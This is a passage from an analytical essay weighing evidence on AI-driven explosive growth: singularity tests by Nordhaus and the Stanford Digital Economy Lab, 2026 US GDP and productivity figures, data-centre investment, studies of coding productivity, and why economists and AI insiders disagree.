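Improvements also take time to put to use. If that delay is fixed, capability in Li and colleagues' version of the growth law stays finite on every date, however large r is, as it does with Ord's minimum generation time. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the total number of doublings completed eventually doubles about every six months. An observer waiting for a singularity in the strict mathematical sense would never see one, even during an intelligence explosion by any ordinary definition.

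Waiting for certainty also leaves little time to act. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare its response and wants a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. In Li and colleagues' example with doublings, it has to begin while software efficiency still takes at least 5.6 months to double. Chan and colleagues used an estimate that software efficiency was already doubling every 4.5 months.

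## What economic data and growth forecasts show

Outsiders can check little of the evidence about the research loop because it belongs to the companies doing the research. The economic loop should be easier to observe. If machines were starting to replace workers across the economy, official statistics would eventually show faster growth in output per hour, a smaller share of income going to workers, and heavy investment in machines that need few people to run them.

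This could take several years, though. Suppose a fully automated sector starts at 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. In its first year it adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, far less than statisticians' routine revisions. It adds 1.6 points in its fifth year and 3.2 in its sixth. Ordinary growth figures are therefore weak evidence against the earliest stage of an explosion, and measures that would change before total output does are useful.

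### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus proposed six such measures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper that first circulated in 2015 (Nordhaus, 2021). He used "economic singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly throughout the economy.

Nordhaus thought that people who write about the singularity pay too much attention to the speed of computers and too little to the value of what they produce. In the nineteenth century, "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, were in great demand. Machines ended that demand and are now millions of billions of times faster, but arithmetic did not come to make up most of the economy. Computing can do so only if the amount people buy rises faster than its price falls, which is the same condition as Quiggin's knife-edge.

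| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Failed or unclear | No regular estimates |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | 2.4% over the past year, close to the long-run average |
| Capital's share of income rises | Barely passed | Workers' share is the lowest since at least 1947 |
| Capital grows faster than output | Failed or unclear | Economists disagree about which direction to expect |
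| Information technology's share of capital rises | Barely passed | Its share of equipment is back at the level of the early 2000s |
| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | Failed or unclear | No regular estimates |

The two shares that passed were rising so slowly that they would have taken about a century to reach the levels Nordhaus associated with a singularity. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

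Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests, keeping only the three that statisticians can follow regularly. One of the tests it drops, the ratio of capital to output, could rise or fall. Firms might install many machines before automation goes far enough to increase output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, when machines no longer have to wait for workers, each one should produce more, which would lower it.

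The lab added other measures, bringing the total to twelve. In July 2026 it rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two, mild on four and neutral on six, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The neutral measures included total output, output per hour and the efficiency with which the economy uses all its inputs.

The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have continued to rise as they did before. The lab compares recent figures with what it would expect if each trend had stopped in 2010, so a trend that continues unchanged can earn a strong rating. This comparison is reasonable if the transformation is slow and began long ago, but it can't show that recent AI has changed anything.

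A better test of the economic loop is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would make both the product and the machines that produce it without any paid labour. The share is flat or falling slightly for electronics, and in the industry where it is highest, it is below a peak from earlier this century. So the loop that Binder describes hasn't visibly begun, even in the industries where it might start.

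Interest rates could give an earlier signal, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The lab finds that ten-year rates, adjusted for inflation, are somewhat high but not clearly outside their usual range. High rates have many other possible causes, such as government borrowing.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The lab's July ratings came before a strong third quarter, in which US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The table compares the latest estimates for the past four quarters with the first estimates. The earlier figures come from the bureau's *GDP Price Index* page (2026) and, for the latest estimate of late 2025, from *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

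| Quarter | First estimate of annual growth rate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Over the four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3%, below the average of 3.1% since 1947. Revisions changed each of these figures by at least half a percentage point. The strong quarter's growth may also not last. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) includes a late-November estimate of 2.9% growth for the current quarter.

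Output per hour is a better test than GDP, which also depends on how many hours people work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), it raised the estimate to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. In March, the bureau had put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. If 4.9% is now the highest since 2020, later revisions must have lowered the 2025 figure.

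Output per hour rose by 2.4% over the past year and has risen by 2.3% a year since late 2019. That is clearly faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but it only returns growth to about its 2.2% average since 1947. Much of the increase in growth came before AI was good enough to do much work.

Productivity growth in some parts of the economy differs greatly from the average. Output per hour in companies outside finance rose by 5% over the past year, a pace that would double it in about 14 years. Their profit per unit of output rose by nearly 19%. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. The economic loop needs factories that can make machines with fewer and fewer people, so the manufacturing figure counts against the idea that the loop has started. The corporate figure is the best recent evidence that something has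 changed, but it covers only one year and is hard to reconcile with the much smaller gain for business as a whole.

Workers now receive 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.4%. If that gap persisted, and business prices rose in step with consumer prices, the workers' share would take about a century to fall to 10%. That decline is no faster than the trends that led Nordhaus to call the singularity distant. The economy also doesn't seem to be held back by scarce human work, because pay should then be rising sharply.

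### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP both by being useful and through spending on data centres. A company that spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, adds $4 billion to American GDP even if no customer ever uses it. Spending the same amount the following year keeps GDP at that higher level but doesn't raise it further, so construction contributes to growth only while spending on it keeps rising.

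Faster investment explains much of the acceleration in the third quarter, though imports also rose. The economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), when growth was still estimated at 3.4%, that AI investment was contributing a lot to growth, but much less after subtracting imported goods. The largest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, which are goods that firms have produced but not yet sold. Neither AI investment nor investment in inventories shows that AI is helping anyone to produce more.

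Gains from using AI should appear as higher output per hour. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026). Statisticians calculate productivity by dividing output by hours, so fast growth with weak hiring is the same fact as high productivity, not separate evidence of it. Mutikani also reports that economists expect AI spending to bring large gains but don't think it has done so yet.

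Quiggin thinks that if AI transforms only a few fields, most of the money invested in data centres will be lost and construction will stop abruptly. GDP growth would then lose the contribution from construction, but firms could keep using the existing data centres, probably at lower prices. A slump in AI investment would therefore not mean that the technology had failed to raise productivity.

### From faster tasks to more output

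Gains from AI should be easiest to find in programming, which is among the things AI does best. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, so even the increase in releases may overstate the added benefit to users.

Weak links could explain most of this loss, because releasing software also requires people to decide what to build, check the code and fix what goes wrong. Suppose coding originally made up about 36% of the work, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work is 0.5. If coding becomes 2.8 times as productive and the other work doesn't change, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

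These figures may make the problem look more permanent than it is. Programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time on the other work, and AI may get better at that too. The 180% figure is also the top of the range, and it would exaggerate the gain in coding productivity if the added code included many small or discarded changes. Still, measuring AI's economic effect by the amount of code it writes will greatly overstate that effect.

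Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms. An executive could easily miss a gain of 1% or 2%, so the survey doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter in national statistics, but it does make a large effect unlikely at the time. If the remaining tenth of firms were of average size and had all become 10% more productive, they would have raised total productivity by 1%.

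None of this contradicts METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic, since a faster research loop needn't have reached other firms yet.

### Gains that come late or go unmeasured

Technologies that many industries can use often take decades to raise productivity much. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, at first replacing the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Computers followed a similar pattern, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was among the first to measure how much their benefits depended on changes in how firms organised work.

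Measured productivity can fall while organisations reorganise around AI. A hospital that pays staff to redesign its procedures around AI has higher costs immediately, but treats no more patients until the new procedures work. Statisticians don't count most of that effort as investment, although it may be worth as much to the hospital as a new building.

Electricity took decades to transform factories, which is a good reason not to treat today's figures as final evidence about AI. But the comparison is a poor argument for a sudden change, because the transformation was slow and never made the economy double every few years. Someone who expects AI to do so needs a further reason to think that firms will reorganise much faster this time. For example, AI might do much of the reorganising itself, or new firms that start out with AI might displace old ones. Without some limit on how long the delay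 can last, people could also use it to explain away any number of disappointing years.

The other reply is that GDP leaves out much of what AI provides. If a free chatbot answers a legal question that would have cost someone $200, the person is better off and GDP is lower. Nordhaus's sixth test is meant to detect this kind of unrecorded gain. The Stanford lab hopes to track it with GDP-B, which counts the benefits people get from free goods.

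Such gains could be large, but the economic loop would still show up in the data, because firms buy and sell robots, steel and electricity, and statisticians record the transactions. Even if statisticians got the prices wrong, an economy that doubled its stock of machines every year or two would need far more energy. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, growth in American energy use is near its historical average, and growth in electricity generation is only slightly above it.

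### Two groups of forecasters

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and divided their sources into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all the economists expect AI to add less than three percentage points a year to growth, while the insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30% a year.

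This split already existed in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median expert put the chance at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%. The institute then had them read one another's arguments and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. Afterwards the experts' median was still 25%, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

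In a second, more in-depth attempt, the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their forecasts came no closer together.

These results conflict less directly with the collected forecasts than they seem to. A forecaster can expect AI to add one percentage point a year for the next decade and still think there is a one in four chance of explosive growth at some point this century. The scenarios by Korinek, Jones and colleagues describe what would follow from a given pace of automation, without estimating how likely that pace is.

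### Why argument hasn't settled it

The disagreement about growth is at least partly about how economies work, not just about what AI will be able to do. Some economists may underestimate AI, but Moll and Imas expect a great deal of it and still doubt that double-digit growth is near.

The Asterisk Magazine essay, by a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years, offers a simpler explanation: "Our arguments are weak." Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces growth that heads towards infinity on some assumptions and ordinary growth on others. Readers can choose the assumptions they already found plausible, so the model gives them little reason to change beliefs they formed from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI.

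People with different starting beliefs can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose both groups see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who gave explosive growth a 25% chance should move to 50%, while someone who gave it 2.5% should move to only about 7%, which widens the gap between them in percentage points. To bring the second person up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth were coming as if it weren't. One good quarter of productivity growth is much weaker evidence than that, since ordinary economies have good quarters too.

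Economists and AI researchers also draw on different experience. Economists know that American growth stayed near 2% per person through electricity, cars and computers, so they expect it to stay there through the next technology. AI researchers have repeatedly seen supposed limits overcome within a few years. Quiggin noticed the same contrast in 2005. People whose lives centred on computers and the internet felt that they were living through unprecedented change, but technological progress outside that sector had become very slow. The average American was spending more time in the car to get to work and do the shopping than a generation earlier.

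Neither group's experience is a fair sample. The long record of steady growth contains no period when machines could do most human work, and rapid progress inside AI companies is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a building firm can change. The essay's explanation seems right but incomplete, because the 2022 tournament took place before most of the AI progress that might have changed the superforecasters' minds. Several years' experience of using a technology is a different kind of evidence from arguments about its future.

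### Results that would embarrass each side

One quarter of fast productivity growth shouldn't discredit any forecaster, but several years of it could. If American output per hour grew by 5% a year for three years, it would rise by about 16%, compared with 7% at the pace since 2019. Economists who expect AI to add less than a percentage point would then have been badly wrong, unless the growth was only a recovery from a recession. It would not contradict Moll and Imas, whose baseline for advanced economies is already growth of 4–5%. They would have to reconsider if growth went above 10%, particularly if workers' share of income was falling quickly and machines were making more machines with hardly any labour.

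The result hardest to reconcile with predictions of explosive growth would be very capable AI in a slow-growing economy. Suppose that by the mid-2030s AI could do most office work more cheaply than people, most firms had used it for years, and output per hour was still growing by 2% a year. Expensive robots might explain part of the slow growth, but if robots were also cheap and plentiful, the main remaining explanations would be weak links or a lack of demand. A sharp rise in pay for the remaining human work would point to weak links. If AI turned out to be unable to do the work, the people who predicted explosive growth would have been wrong about AI, but their economic argument would remain untested.

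Many of these forecasts are hard to discredit because their deadlines are so distant. Suppose someone puts the chance of explosive growth before 2100 at 25% and thinks it equally likely to begin in any remaining year. If it hasn't begun by the end of 2035, that person should still put the chance at about 23%. Moll and Ho's bet with MacAskill's side, by contrast, will have a winner by the end of 2033.
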